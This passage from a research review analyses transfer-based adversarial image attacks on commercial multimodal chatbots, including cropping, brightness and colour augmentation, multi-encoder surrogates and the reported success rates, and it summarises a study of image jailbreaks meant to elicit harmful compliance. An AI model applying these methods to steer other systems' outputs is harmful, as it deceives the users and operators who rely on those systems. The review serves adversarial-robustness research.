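At each step, M-Attack takes one random crop covering 50% to 100% of the current image's area, enlarges it to full size and moves its vector towards that of the target image. This resembles DI but changes the image more. A square crop of half the area has its sides lengthened by about 41%, compared with at most 10% in the original DI. Pixels outside the crop receive no gradient in that step.

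When Li and colleagues stopped cropping the adversarial image, most attacks failed, but leaving only the target image uncropped made little difference. They also replaced cropping with other transformations. Rotation and shifting, which also push part of the picture out of the frame, worked reasonably well, while random colour changes did much worse.

The size of the crop mattered too. The table shows success rates on 100 images, counting any similarity score above 0.3 as a success.

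| Share of the picture in each crop | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–40% | 57% | 63% | 0% |
| 10–90% | 90% | 81% | 12% |
| 50–90% | 95% | 85% | 22% |
| 50–100% | 95% | 78% | 26% |

Li and colleagues argue that crops should overlap, so that successive steps build up the same content, but that each crop should also include something new. Any square crop with at least half the picture's area contains the middle 41% of its width and height, so every step with crops this large works on that central region, while two crops with a tenth of the area each may share no pixels. The difference between the last two rows is too small to matter with 100 images.

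Cropping also depends on good surrogates, and the choice of surrogate can matter about as much as the choice of crop. M-Attack uses three versions of CLIP, and replacing them with a single one reduced success by about 40%. The effect of removing one version varied by chatbot. Removing ViT-B/32 lowered success on Claude 3.5 from 26% to 3%, but on GPT-4o only from 95% to 91%. Removing the largest version lowered success on Gemini 2.0 from 78% to 39%.

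### Are newer chatbots harder to fool?

M-Attack's reported success rates are much lower in tests from 2026, but those tests also use a stricter threshold. Li and colleagues reported results at several thresholds for a larger set of 1,000 images, which allows a fairer comparison. The first two rows below are for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5. The third row, from *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), and the fourth, from Jia and colleagues, are for GPT-5.4 and versions of Gemini 3.1 and Claude 4.6.

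| M-Attack test | GPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older chatbots, threshold 0.3 | 86.8% | 76.3% | 19.4% |
| Older chatbots, threshold 0.5 | 61.4% | 44.4% | 5.5% |
| 2026 chatbots, threshold 0.5 (Nie and colleagues) | 29.1% | 38.2% | 42.8% |
| 2026 chatbots, threshold 0.5 (Jia and colleagues) | 21.9% | 31.2% | 42.5% |

Raising the threshold alone cuts the success rate on GPT-4o by 25 points. At the same threshold, M-Attack still does much worse on GPT-5.4 than on GPT-4o, and somewhat worse on the newer Gemini. But newer chatbots are not always harder to fool, since success on Claude rose from 5.5% to about 43%.

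The comparison is still rough. Jia and colleagues gave M-Attack five surrogates instead of three, and they count a score of exactly 0.5 as a success, whereas Nie and colleagues require more than 0.5. We might expect both differences to raise the rates in the last row, but those rates are the same or lower, so other details of the tests must also affect the results.

### More crops per step

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents M-Attack-v2, which averages over several crops per step where M-Attack uses one. When Jia and colleagues gave both attacks the same five surrogates, M-Attack succeeded 34.8% of the time across six commercial chatbots and M-Attack-v2 succeeded 53.7% of the time. As on open chatbots, the gain also includes the effect of M-Attack-v2's different use of target images.

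Nie and colleagues tested a single attack, O-Attack, with different numbers of crops. O-Attack compares the adversarial and target images at several late layers of each surrogate encoder and also uses captions of the two images. It averages over random crops and penalises perturbations whose match to the target varies a lot between crops or surrogates. Average success on six recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6, rose from 71.7% with three crops to 75.2% with five and 77.3% with eight.

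The rate with ten crops was 81.4%, but this figure is taken from the main result on 1,000 image pairs. The other rates are whole percentages on each chatbot, which suggests a smaller sample, probably 100 pairs. The rise of about six points from three to eight crops is therefore a safer estimate of what averaging adds.

O-Attack also varies the surrogates themselves through dropout, which switches off random parts of them at each step. Average success was 81.4% with dropout and 71.2% without it, but the second figure again seems to come from the smaller sample. Three other dropout schedules, apparently tested on samples of that size, reached between 72.7% and 75.8%, only two to five points better than no dropout. The chosen schedule may be better than these, but the difference in sample size makes it hard to tell by how much.

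Hu, Yu and colleagues combine several of these ideas in *Transferable Visual Adversarial Attacks for Proprietary Multimodal Large Language Models*. They report captioning success rates of up to 84.8% on GPT-4o and 47.1% on Claude 3.5, with half the usual perturbation budget. The team's later *Omni-Attack* (2026) describes a mixture of random cropping, padding and simulated JPEG compression that gives each surrogate its own altered copy of the image. The attack also skips random parts of the surrogates.

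The 47.1% on Claude 3.5 is far above M-Attack's 5% at the same budget, but the attacks differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to augmentation. Their tests may also differ. *Omni-Attack* counts an attack as successful only if the judge finds the target category in the chatbot's description and does not find the original category.

### Changing brightness and colour

Jia and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of augmentations on commercial chatbots. Their attack, IAU-FOA, matches the adversarial image to the target in five surrogate encoders. It compares the vectors for the whole images, and it also clusters the vectors for small patches and matches similar clusters. The surrogates are three versions of CLIP, the encoder of the small open chatbot InternVL3-1B, and DINOv2, which was trained on images without captions.

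The paper also introduces a new augmentation, visual-invariance augmentation (VIA), meant to imitate differences in exposure and white balance. It multiplies every pixel by a brightness factor $s$ and each colour channel $c$ (red, green or blue) by its own random gain $\beta_c$:

$$T(x)_c=\beta_c\,s\,x_c,\qquad s\in\left\{\tfrac14,\tfrac12,1,2,4\right\},\qquad \beta_c\sim U(0.5,\,1.5)$$

Each step uses five copies, one for each brightness factor, with new colour gains for every copy. Suppose a pixel has red, green and blue values of 200, 120 and 40. With $s=\tfrac12$ and gains of 1.2, 0.8 and 1.5, they become 120, 48 and 30. With $s=4$ and a red gain of 1.5, the red value becomes 1,200, far above the normal maximum of 255, and the formula does not clip it.

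VIA is closely related to SI. Multiplying SI's five factors (1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16) by four gives exactly VIA's brightness factors. The chain rule shows what this does to the gradient:

$$\big[\nabla_xL(f(T(x)))\big]_c=s\,\beta_c\,\big[G(T(x))\big]_c$$

If the gradients at the five copies were about the same size and the colour gains averaged out, the brightest copy would supply $4/7.75=16/31$ of the total, the same share that SI gives the undimmed image. The copy at the original brightness would supply only 13%. VIA therefore puts most weight on overexposed copies, unless the surrogates' gradients shrink as the picture brightens. Unlike SI, VIA also uses colour gains to vary the copies at every step.

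Jia and colleagues tested VIA against DI, SI, Admix, SSA and SIA on six commercial chatbots. They used 100 pairs of source and target images and kept all other attack settings fixed. VIA had the highest success rate on every chatbot, and Admix came second on average.

| Augmentation | Mean success rate | Mean similarity score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 0.551 |
| Admix | 81.8% | 0.634 |
| VIA | 85.5% | 0.659 |

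DI, SI, SSA and SIA all had lower averages than Admix. SIA had a large lead over Admix on classifiers, but it had none on closed or open chatbots.

VIA's benefit varied widely between chatbots:

| Chatbot | Without augmentation | With VIA | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77% | 85% | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 75% | 85% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 61% | 81% | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50% | 81% | 31 |
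| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% | 89% | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79% | 92% | 13 |

With 100 pairs, each gain has a standard error of about five or six points if the two runs are treated as independent. The gains on the two Gemini models could be mostly chance, but those on the GPT models and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are too large for that. VIA was also one of the most important parts of the attack. Removing it lowered average success by 18 points, compared with 16 points for removing the matching of patch clusters.

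### Was the comparison fair?

The attack without augmentation probably still used random crops. Jia and colleagues prepare the spatial views of the pictures separately from changes in brightness and colour, and they held the other settings fixed. A 67.5% success rate would also be surprising without cropping, given how badly M-Attack did without it, although matching patch clusters might make up for some of the loss. If the crops remained, the 18 points are what VIA adds to cropping, and augmentation's total benefit is larger.

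This would also reconcile two results that seem to conflict. Random colour changes did badly in M-Attack's tests, where they replaced cropping, but in VIA they probably accompany it. Changes in brightness and colour may help when added to cropping, even if they work poorly in its place.

The number of copies is a bigger problem, because the attack without augmentation had none to average. SI, Admix, SSA, SIA and VIA each used five copies per step, so VIA's lead over the other four does not come from averaging more gradients. But if each of VIA's copies had its own crop, some of its 18-point gain would come from averaging over five crops, which also helped O-Attack. A run with five crops and no brightness or colour changes would separate the two effects.

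Using five copies for every method may also favour some methods over others. The original versions of Admix, SSA and SIA use far more. Five may be too few for SIA's noisy gradients, though the attack has more chances to average out the noise over 300 steps than over the ten usual on classifiers.

VIA's lead over Admix is only 3.7 points. The experiment has 600 trials for each augmentation, but they reuse the same 100 image pairs on six chatbots, and a pair that works on one chatbot is more likely to work on another. Let $r$ be the correlation between the results for the same pair on two chatbots. Treating the two augmentations as independent, the standard error of the difference is

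$$\sqrt{\frac{0.855\times0.145+0.818\times0.182}{600}\,(1+5r)}.$$

The standard error is 2.1 points if the correlation between chatbots is $r=0$, 3.4 if $r=0.3$ and 5.2 if $r=1$. Even at $r=0$, a lead of 3.7 points is less than two standard errors. The true error is probably somewhat smaller, because both augmentations were tested on the same pairs and an easy pair helps both. A proper calculation would take the difference between VIA and Admix for each pair, average it over the six chatbots, and measure how much it varies from pair to pair.

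The attack's settings may also have favoured VIA, because Jia and colleagues chose them by testing the full method, including VIA, on the same six chatbots. The mean of 85.5% came from using ten patch clusters. With eight clusters, the mean was 79.3%, which is lower than the result for Admix. With every other number they tried, it was between 82.2% and 83.8%. Admix might have done better with settings chosen for it. The evidence that augmentation helps is therefore much stronger than the evidence that VIA is better than Admix.

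The absolute rates are also too high to expect in general. On the full set of 1,000 pairs, IAU-FOA averaged 75.0% on the same six chatbots, about ten points less than on the 100 pairs. M-Attack-v2 also dropped about ten points, from 63.8% to 53.7%, as did MPCAttack, an attack that combines surrogates trained in different ways, from 69.0% to 58.9%. The smaller set was evidently easier for all three attacks. Since the gaps between them barely changed, the comparisons between augmentations may generalize better than the rates.

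### The test on newer models in August 2026

Jia and colleagues repeated the test of complete attacks on five newer chatbots in August 2026, again with 1,000 pairs and the same threshold.

| Chatbot | M-Attack-v2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA, with VIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.5% | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.6% | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 68.3% | 75.6% |
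| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 71.3% | 81.2% |
| Average | 41.7% | 45.2% | 66.7% |

The GPT-5.6 models were harder to fool than GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, on which IAU-FOA had succeeded 67.2% and 69.6% of the time. Its rate on Gemini 3.7 Flash was slightly higher than on the two earlier Gemini models, and its rate on Claude Opus 5 was between its rates on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. The overall average is therefore lower mainly because of the GPT models, which also make up three of the five chatbots in this test, up from two of six in the earlier one.

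IAU-FOA beat the better of the two older attacks by about 30 points on each GPT-5.6 model, but by only seven on Claude Opus 5 and ten on Gemini 3.7 Flash. VIA had also helped more on the earlier GPT models than on Gemini, so it may explain part of this pattern. But the August test had no run without VIA, and the new patch-matching method could be responsible instead.

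## Does augmentation help targeted and untargeted attacks equally?

Jia and colleagues compared augmentations for a targeted attack on commercial chatbots, whereas the comparison on Qwen2-VL used an untargeted attack. A targeted attack must make the victim model produce an output the attacker chose, while an untargeted attack only has to make it produce a wrong one, so a result for one may not hold for the other.

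Take a classifier with 1,000 labels, and write $z'_k$ for the victim's score for label $k$ on the adversarial image. With $y$ for the correct label and $t$ for the attacker's choice, the two kinds of success are

$$\text{untargeted: } z'_k>z'_y\ \text{ for at least one } k\neq y,\qquad \text{targeted: } z'_t>z'_k\ \text{ for every } k\neq t.$$

An untargeted attack needs just one of 999 inequalities to hold. A targeted attack needs all 999.

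Suppose the victim scores a photograph of a cat at 8 for "cat", 6 for "dog", 5 for "fox" and 1 for "bench", and the attacker wants "bench". The attack succeeds on the surrogate, but on the victim it lowers "cat" by 3 and raises "bench" by only 4. Both end at 5, so the victim answers "dog". The attack's effect on "cat" transferred well enough to remove the correct answer, but its effect on "bench" did not transfer well enough to produce the target.

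In *On Success and Simplicity* (not the 2026 retrieval study of the same name), Zhao, Liu and Larson (2021) measured how much the choice of target affects an attack's success. An attack with cross-entropy loss succeeded 89.9% of the time when the target was the label ranked second for the clean image, and 25.1% of the time when it was the lowest-ranked label. Targeting the second-ranked label is almost an untargeted attack, since the image only has to cross the nearest decision boundary.

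### Classifiers: DI, more steps and another loss

Before 2021, researchers widely believed that targeted attacks barely transferred unless the attacker trained extra models for each target class. Zhao, Liu and Larson argued that earlier tests had stopped too soon, typically after 20 steps or fewer. Untargeted attacks converge quickly, but targeted ones keep improving for much longer.

They also found that DI alone gave substantial targeted transfer, while TI or momentum alone made little difference. Combining all three worked best. Momentum had more than doubled untargeted transfer from Inception v3 to Inception v4, so it helps untargeted attacks much more than targeted ones. They attribute this to momentum steadying the attack's path without making the gradient point more accurately at the target. DI draws new settings at every step, whereas TI applies the same blur each time.

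The table shows targeted success with all three methods, for images made on ResNet-50.

| Victim | Loss | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | Cross-entropy | 26.9% | 39.4% | 42.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | Logit | 29.3% | 63.3% | 72.5% |
| Inception v3 | Cross-entropy | 2.4% | 3.8% | 4.1% |
| Inception v3 | Logit | 3.0% | 7.2% | 9.4% |

The logit loss is $-z_t$, the target class's score with its sign reversed. At 20 steps it hardly differs from cross-entropy, so its advantage would not have shown up in a short test. But even 300 steps had little effect against Inception v3.

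Zhao, Liu and Larson attribute the advantage to the size of the gradient. With respect to the target's score, the cross-entropy gradient is $p_t-1$, which shrinks to almost nothing as the surrogate becomes certain of the target. The gradient of the logit loss is always $-1$. But the update rule they print divides each gradient by its total size and keeps only the signs of the accumulated result, so a gradient that merely shrank would produce the same steps. Under that rule, the losses must differ in direction:

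$$-\nabla_x L_{\text{CE}}=(1-p_t)\Big(\nabla_x z_t-\sum_{k\neq t}q_k\nabla_x z_k\Big),\qquad -\nabla_x L_{\text{logit}}=\nabla_x z_t,$$

where $q_k=p_k/(1-p_t)$ is the share of the remaining probability that the surrogate gives to label $k$. Cross-entropy also pushes down the target's rivals, weighted by how the surrogate ranks them. That effort is partly wasted on a victim with different rivals. The C&W loss, which subtracts the strongest rival's score from the target's, did consistently worse than the logit loss, which fits this account.

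Changing the loss function can improve targeted success without changing untargeted success. In a test on Google Cloud Vision, researchers submitted 100 targeted images for each of two losses, with each image made on four classifiers at once. The target appeared among the returned labels for 18% of images with the logit loss and 7% with cross-entropy. The correct label disappeared for 51% of images with either loss.

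When the team removed the perturbation budget, the images showed recognisable features of the target class. They concluded that targeted transfer relies on meaningful features that many models learn, while an untargeted attack can succeed by disturbing patterns that people would not notice. If so, augmentation should help a targeted attack most when it forces the perturbation to form such features, and varying the size and position of the picture is a plausible way to do that.

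Later targeted attacks on classifiers kept this approach. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) uses DI, TI and momentum with 300 steps. It also gives the surrogate a local part of the image and rewards similar features in the part and the whole. Combining it with SI or Admix raised targeted success further, so augmentation beyond DI also helps. In *BlackboxBench* (2023), targeted attacks were still far less transferable than untargeted ones, even with extra steps, the logit loss and a larger budget. Methods that modify the surrogate narrowed this gap most.

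### When the chosen word is "unknown"

The second measurement by Cheng and colleagues is the closest thing to an untargeted comparison of the classic augmentations on chatbots. It uses the same attack as their word-match test, but with "unknown" as the target reply. They then compute the CLIPScore between the victim model's caption and the clean photograph, and a lower score means a stronger attack.

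| Augmentation | InstructBLIP surrogate, 8 victims | LLaVA-1.5 surrogate, 5 victims |
|---|---|---|
| Unattacked image | 25.6 | 26.8 |
| None | 18.0 | 21.2 |
| DI | 21.5 | 23.9 |
| TI | 21.3 | 23.2 |
| SIA | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| SI | 18.5 | 21.9 |
| Admix | 17.5 | 19.7 |
| Brightness change | 16.1 | 19.8 |
| Printed words | 16.1 | 19.2 |
| Second picture pasted in as a patch | 15.7 | 19.1 |

DI and TI had raised the word-match rate on all 13 victim models, but here they weakened the attack on 12 of them. With DI, captions moved only a little over half as far from the photograph as they did without augmentation.

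The exception was a version of InstructBLIP on which the plain attack scored 19.3. That value is doubtful, because the same attack scored about 16.2 on the same model in three closely related tests, with reworded questions, faint noise or a very light blur. If 16.2 is right, DI and TI did harm on all 13 victims, and Admix's small lead over the plain attack in the first column disappears. Admix's lead in the second column holds on every victim.

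The attack still optimises for one fixed word, and its loss does not reward moving away from the correct description. CLIPScore therefore measures a side effect, and the result does not show that DI and TI are bad for untargeted attacks in general. Cheng and colleagues do not report how often the victim models output "unknown", or the CLIPScore for the images aimed at "suicide", so either the target word or the measure could have caused the reversal.

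"Unknown" is also an odd target. A victim model could reply with that word alone, which describes nothing, or could write "a cat on an unknown object", which contains the word and still fits the picture. A plain attack might also garble the caption without producing the word, which would count in the attack's favor under CLIPScore but not under a word-match test.

The averages hide this too. If a ruined caption scores 15 and an unaffected one scores 25.6, an average of 21.5 could mean that the attack ruined 39% of captions or that it made every caption slightly worse.

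On classifiers, where untargeted success is clear-cut, geometric changes help a great deal. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* tested several of them with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and ConViT, a vision transformer, as the victim. Momentum alone succeeded 13.7% of the time. Affine changes, which include shifting, scaling and rotation, raised this to 41.3%, and perspective changes raised it to 49.3%. More freedom to distort the image was not always better, since elastic warping reached only 23.0%.

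A controlled test on chatbots would push the image away from its own description, use the same measure throughout, and vary only whether augmentation is used. Until someone runs that test on these models, the safest reading of the "unknown" results is that an augmentation can make a chosen word more likely without making captions less accurate.

### One attack scored both ways

*Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) allows a closer comparison of the two goals. Its attack, MPCAttack, combines features from CLIP, InternVL3-1B and DINOv2. A targeted attack succeeds if a judge model scores similarity to the target's caption above 0.5, and an untargeted attack succeeds if the judge scores similarity to the original image's caption below 0.5. Both success rates apparently come from the same adversarial images.

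The table gives results for 1,000 ImageNet pictures.

| Victim | M-Attack, targeted | M-Attack, untargeted | MPCAttack, targeted | MPCAttack, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17.3% | 54.3% | 32.5% | 84.9% |
| InternVL3-8B | 68.1% | 90.8% | 88.7% | 99.1% |
| GPT-5 | 67.6% | 88.7% | 88.0% | 99.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 49.2% | 81.3% | 78.9% | 97.6% |
| Claude 3.5 | 3.5% | 53.2% | 8.2% | 66.7% |

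The untargeted rate is higher in every case, and the gap is very large on Claude 3.5. The test itself may account for part of that gap. Chain of Attack, a weak method here, had a targeted rate of 0.1% on Claude 3.5 but an untargeted rate of 36.1%, compared with 5% to 7% on the other three commercial chatbots. Without a rate for unattacked pictures, it is hard to know how many of those successes only reflect two differently worded captions of the same scene.

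Whether a better attack helps both goals equally depends on whether one measures the percentage points gained or the share of failures eliminated. Across the four commercial chatbots, MPCAttack's average lead over M-Attack was 19 points for targeted success and 12 for untargeted success. But M-Attack's untargeted rate was already 79%, so it could rise by at most 21 points. MPCAttack cut untargeted failures by more than half and targeted failures by only a third. Any comparison of augmentation gains across the two goals would have the same problem.

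These results don't isolate augmentation, because both attacks crop the image at random at every step. What they do isolate, in one experiment, is the loss. Let $a$ be the similarity between the adversarial and target features, and $b$ the similarity between the adversarial and original features. The loss is then

$$L=-\frac{\omega a}{\tau}+\log\big(e^{a/\tau}+e^{b/\tau}\big).$$

A larger $\omega$ strengthens the pull towards the target relative to the push away from the original, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss responds. The paper prints a division by $\omega$, but this would weaken the pull as $\omega$ grows, which contradicts its description. Differentiating the loss gives a pull of $(\omega-P)/\tau$ and a push of $(1-P)/\tau$, where $P=e^{a/\tau}/(e^{a/\tau}+e^{b/\tau})$. With $\omega=0.5$, the pull vanishes when the image is equally close to the target and the original, and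 reverses once the image is closer to the target.

The supplement to *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports success on four open chatbots for different values of $\omega$. These are the averages with $\tau=0.2$:

| $\omega$ | Targeted | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25.8% | 94.4% |
| 2 | 65.6% | 92.4% |
| 5 | 49.1% | 85.6% |

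With the same surrogates and cropping, moving from 2 to 0.5 lowered targeted success by 40 points and slightly raised untargeted success. An augmentation study that reported only untargeted success on these victims could miss a large change in how well the attacker controls the caption.

The usual gap reversed on MME, a set of yes-or-no questions about pictures, where MPCAttack's targeted rate on GPT-4o was 63.4% and its untargeted rate was 48.9%. The test used only the MME questions whose correct answer is "yes". If a "yes" to the target picture's question counts as targeted success, as seems likely, a chatbot's tendency to say "yes" when unsure would raise the targeted rate and lower the untargeted one.

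### Choosing the chatbot's words

MPCAttack and M-Attack steer one image towards another, and many captions can count as a match. An attacker who wants particular words has a much narrower target. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022), a study of speech recognition, proposes that transfer gets worse as the target becomes more precise. An attack on a small image classifier may have ten possible targets, but there are about $10^{26}$ sequences of five English words.

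The largest negative result for chatbots fits that idea. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) studied more than 40 open models in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. They used the output-text loss to make images that would lead a chatbot to comply with many kinds of harmful requests. Each image worked on the model it was made on but transferred little or not at all to others, even when the victim had the same vision encoder or language model. Using eight surrogates at once did not help.

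Transfer appeared only between very similar models. When the victims shared the surrogate's starting weights and differed only by extra training data, the judge's score for harmful compliance rose from about 15% to 40–60%, compared with about 87.5% on the surrogate. An attack on eight near-copies of a victim usually transferred well, but it failed against a version whose connecting module had first gone through a separate training stage. Schaeffer and colleagues infer that how a chatbot passes visual information to its language model strongly affects transfer.

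This is compatible with the word-match results, where a shared encoder was enough for some transfer, because making a caption contain one word is far easier than changing how a chatbot answers many different requests. Even on that easier task, the plain attack from LLaVA-1.5 hardly ever worked without augmentation.

Schaeffer and colleagues describe no augmentation, and they optimised each image for 50,000 steps, which left ample room for overfitting. They suggest that an image offers too much freedom, since there are roughly $10^{2{,}000{,}000}$ possible images of 512 by 512 pixels, and that better constraints or regularisation might be necessary. Augmentation is one such constraint. They lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks, and they do not claim that transfer of this kind is impossible.

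## Do the explanations hold for the vision encoders in chatbots?

Most of the evidence for the explanations comes from convolutional ImageNet classifiers, but the vision encoder in a chatbot is usually a transformer trained on pictures and their captions. A vision transformer divides the picture into a fixed grid of square patches, typically 14, 16 or 32 pixels wide. It turns each patch into a vector called a token, and self-attention computes how much each token should draw on every other. The grid affects how the gradient changes when the picture moves, which matters most for the averaging explanation.

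### Do different crops give different gradients?

Averaging the gradients from different copies can remove noise only if those gradients differ. Zhao and colleagues, who developed M-Attack-v2, measured this by taking two random crops of the same picture, keeping the target fixed, and computing the cosine similarity of the two gradients. When the crops' overlap (their shared area divided by the total area they cover) was below 0.8, the similarity averaged below 0.1 over 200 runs. Two crops of equal size with an overlap of 0.8 share 89% of their area, so crops that show almost the same picture can give almost unrelated gradients.

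The encoder produced similar embeddings (output vectors) for the crops even though the gradients were not similar. This is also consistent with the idea that one surrogate can act like several models.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to the patch grid. Suppose the patches are 14 pixels wide and a sharp edge lies in the 14th column. If the picture moves one pixel to the right, the edge falls in the second patch instead of the first. Both tokens change, and self-attention spreads the change to the other tokens. The gradient also has spikes, which are very large values at a few pixels. The gradients $(0,10,0,0)$ and $(0,0,10,0)$ have the same spike one pixel apart, but their cosine similarity is zero. In the team's illustrations, the gradient of the convolutional ResNet-50 kept its pattern when crops overlapped heavily, while the transformer's changed sharply.

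The explanation is plausible, but the measurement doesn't isolate shifts. M-Attack enlarges every crop to full size, so two crops can differ in scale as well as position.

M-Attack also crops the target at random, and the similarity between its gradients at consecutive steps was close to zero. M-Attack-v2 averages over ten crops of the attacked picture, crops the target only mildly, and adds two similar pictures as extra targets. These changes raised the similarity to about 0.2.

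A short calculation shows how much of that rise averaging could explain. Suppose that each crop's gradient consists of a shared part and an independent crop-specific part, and that two single crops have similarity $c$. Two separate averages over $K$ crops then have similarity

$$c_K=\frac{Kc}{1+(K-1)c}.$$

With $K=10$, averaging raises a single-crop similarity of 0.024 to 0.2. Averaging alone could therefore explain the whole rise, although the steadier target probably contributed too.

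The effect on success rates is less certain. In an ablation with 100 image pairs, using only one crop per step lowered success from 68% to 57% on GPT-6 Astra and from 58% to 44% on GPT-6 Luna, two recent OpenAI chatbots. But in the paper's main comparison, what appears to be the same full attack succeeded 60% of the time on Astra and 76% on Luna. The 18-point difference between the two Luna results is larger than the 14-point drop from removing the extra crops. Increasing the number of crops from 5 to 40 raised success from 62% to 70% on Astra, but success on Luna showed no consistent trend.

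Agreement between many crops of one picture is evidently also a poor substitute for agreement between encoders. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) ran M-Attack-v2 with one CLIP encoder as the surrogate and with three. Average success on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash was 9% with one and 50% with three. The single-encoder test seems to have used fewer images, but that can't explain such a large gap. The averaging formula predicts this result when errors from the same surrogate are correlated.

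### Does dimming leave the embedding unchanged?

SI is based on the assumption that dimming a picture barely changes what it represents to the surrogate. To examine where altered pictures are located among a vision encoder's embeddings, Cheng and colleagues altered a picture of a cat 300 times with each method. They then used principal component analysis to plot the embeddings along the two directions in which they vary most.

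Dimming moved the embedding in roughly the same direction as DI, TI, SIA and a separate brightness change. Admix, a pasted patch and printed words moved it in other directions, with the angle increasing in that order.

The team summarised these angles in a score. Let $\mu_m$ be the average direction from the original picture to the copies made with method $m$, and let $j$ run over the $N$ pixel-level methods:

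$$\text{score}(m)=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}|\mu_m-\mu_j|$$

Each difference is an angle of at most 180°. If three pixel-level methods pointed at 10°, 20° and 30° and printed words pointed at 110°, printed words would score 90°.

The score measures only the direction in which the embedding moves, not how far, so it can't show whether the embedding is nearly invariant. A tiny movement in an unusual direction would score highly. Measuring in only two dimensions may also miss much of the movement. The printed formula averages the angles as ordinary numbers, so copies at 179° and −179°, which point almost the same way, would average to 0°, the opposite direction.

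The direction in which an augmentation moves the embedding is a poor predictor of the attack's success. The pixel-level methods all moved it in a similar direction, but with InstructBLIP as the surrogate, DI improved the attack and SI weakened it. The pasted patch deviated more than Admix but did worse with both surrogates.

Cheng and colleagues also used heat maps to see which parts of the picture the encoder relied on. After pixel-level changes or Admix, it still relied mainly on the cat. Printed words made it rely less on the cat, and only they made the embedding match the added content. Printed words also did best with InstructBLIP. Together, these results count somewhat against the view that a good augmentation should leave the surrogate's loss nearly unchanged, although the analysis measured embeddings and not the loss that the attack used.

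Jia and colleagues give another reason to vary brightness and colour, which is to make the perturbation rely less on image statistics specific to the surrogates. This could work even if the embedding changes a lot.

### Is the surrogate's noise in the fine detail?

Yuan and colleagues start from an idea in an earlier study of vision-language models, that the surrogate-specific part of the gradient lies mostly in its high frequencies. If this is right, an attacker could filter that part out directly instead of averaging over altered copies of the image.

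Their attack, FRA-Attack, applies the discrete cosine transform to the gradient, multiplies each frequency by a weight, and transforms the result back. For an image of height $H$ and width $W$, the weight at frequency $(u,v)$ is

$$\phi(d)=(1-d)^{1.5},\qquad d=\sqrt{\frac{u^2+v^2}{H^2+W^2}}.$$

The weight is 1 for a uniform change in brightness, 0.85 at $d=0.1$, 0.35 at $d=0.5$ and 0.03 at $d=0.9$. TI's blur is a similar filter, but SSA doesn't favour coarse patterns on average.

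The table shows the results of removing each part of the attack. The team tested 1,000 image pairs and counted a similarity score above 0.5 as a success.

| Version of the attack | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 44.5% | 76.8% | 50.8% |
| Without the gradient filter | 39.0% | 72.7% | 53.1% |
| Without high-frequency feature matching | 38.7% | 74.0% | 48.1% |

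The filter added 5.5 points on GPT-5.4 and 4.1 on Claude, but subtracted 2.3 on Gemini. Each difference has a standard error of about two points if we treat the runs as independent, so the Gemini result may be chance. The gains fit the idea that fine detail transfers poorly, but they don't show that the detail is specific to the surrogate. When a chatbot resizes a picture, it blends neighbouring pixels, which partly cancels out a pattern that alternates between +16 and −16. A filter that favours coarse patterns could help for that reason alone. Comparing the gradients of several encoders at each frequency would be a more direct test.

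The attack's other half seems to contradict the first, because it matches the high frequencies of the two pictures' patch features. But these are different kinds of frequency. The filter works on pixels, whereas the matching treats the tokens as one long sequence and measures how quickly they change along it:

$$F_k=\sum_{n=0}^{P-1}e_n\cos\!\Big[\frac{\pi}{P}\Big(n+\tfrac12\Big)k\Big],$$

where $e_n$ is the vector for patch $n$ and $P$ is the number of patches. Yuan and colleagues argue that low values of $k$ mostly repeat what the vector for the whole picture already contains, and that high values carry the details that identify the subject.

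That reading is too simple because the image's tokens are ordered row by row, so a high $k$ can reflect broad structure as well as fine detail. With 16-pixel patches, a 224-pixel image has 14 rows of 14 tokens. A smooth change from top to bottom appears mainly at $k=1$, but an equally smooth change from left to right repeats every 14 tokens, so it appears at around $k=28$. The matching may still help, as the table suggests, but perhaps not for the stated reason.

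### Overfitting, flatness and interactions

The overfitting explanation holds up fairly well. Longer runs made SGA transfer worse without SIA but usually better with it, and M-Attack mostly failed without cropping.

The evidence on flatness is only indirect. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* attacked a version of LLaVA that uses an ordinary CLIP encoder, then added random noise to the images. The noise moved the embeddings of adversarial images much further than those of clean ones, which suggests that the attack had found an unstable point. But the attack used the victim model's own weights, and the experiment did not compare how well images from flatter and sharper regions of the loss transferred.

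The published attacks on chatbots do not test the interaction explanation.

### Does transfer depend mostly on similar encoders?

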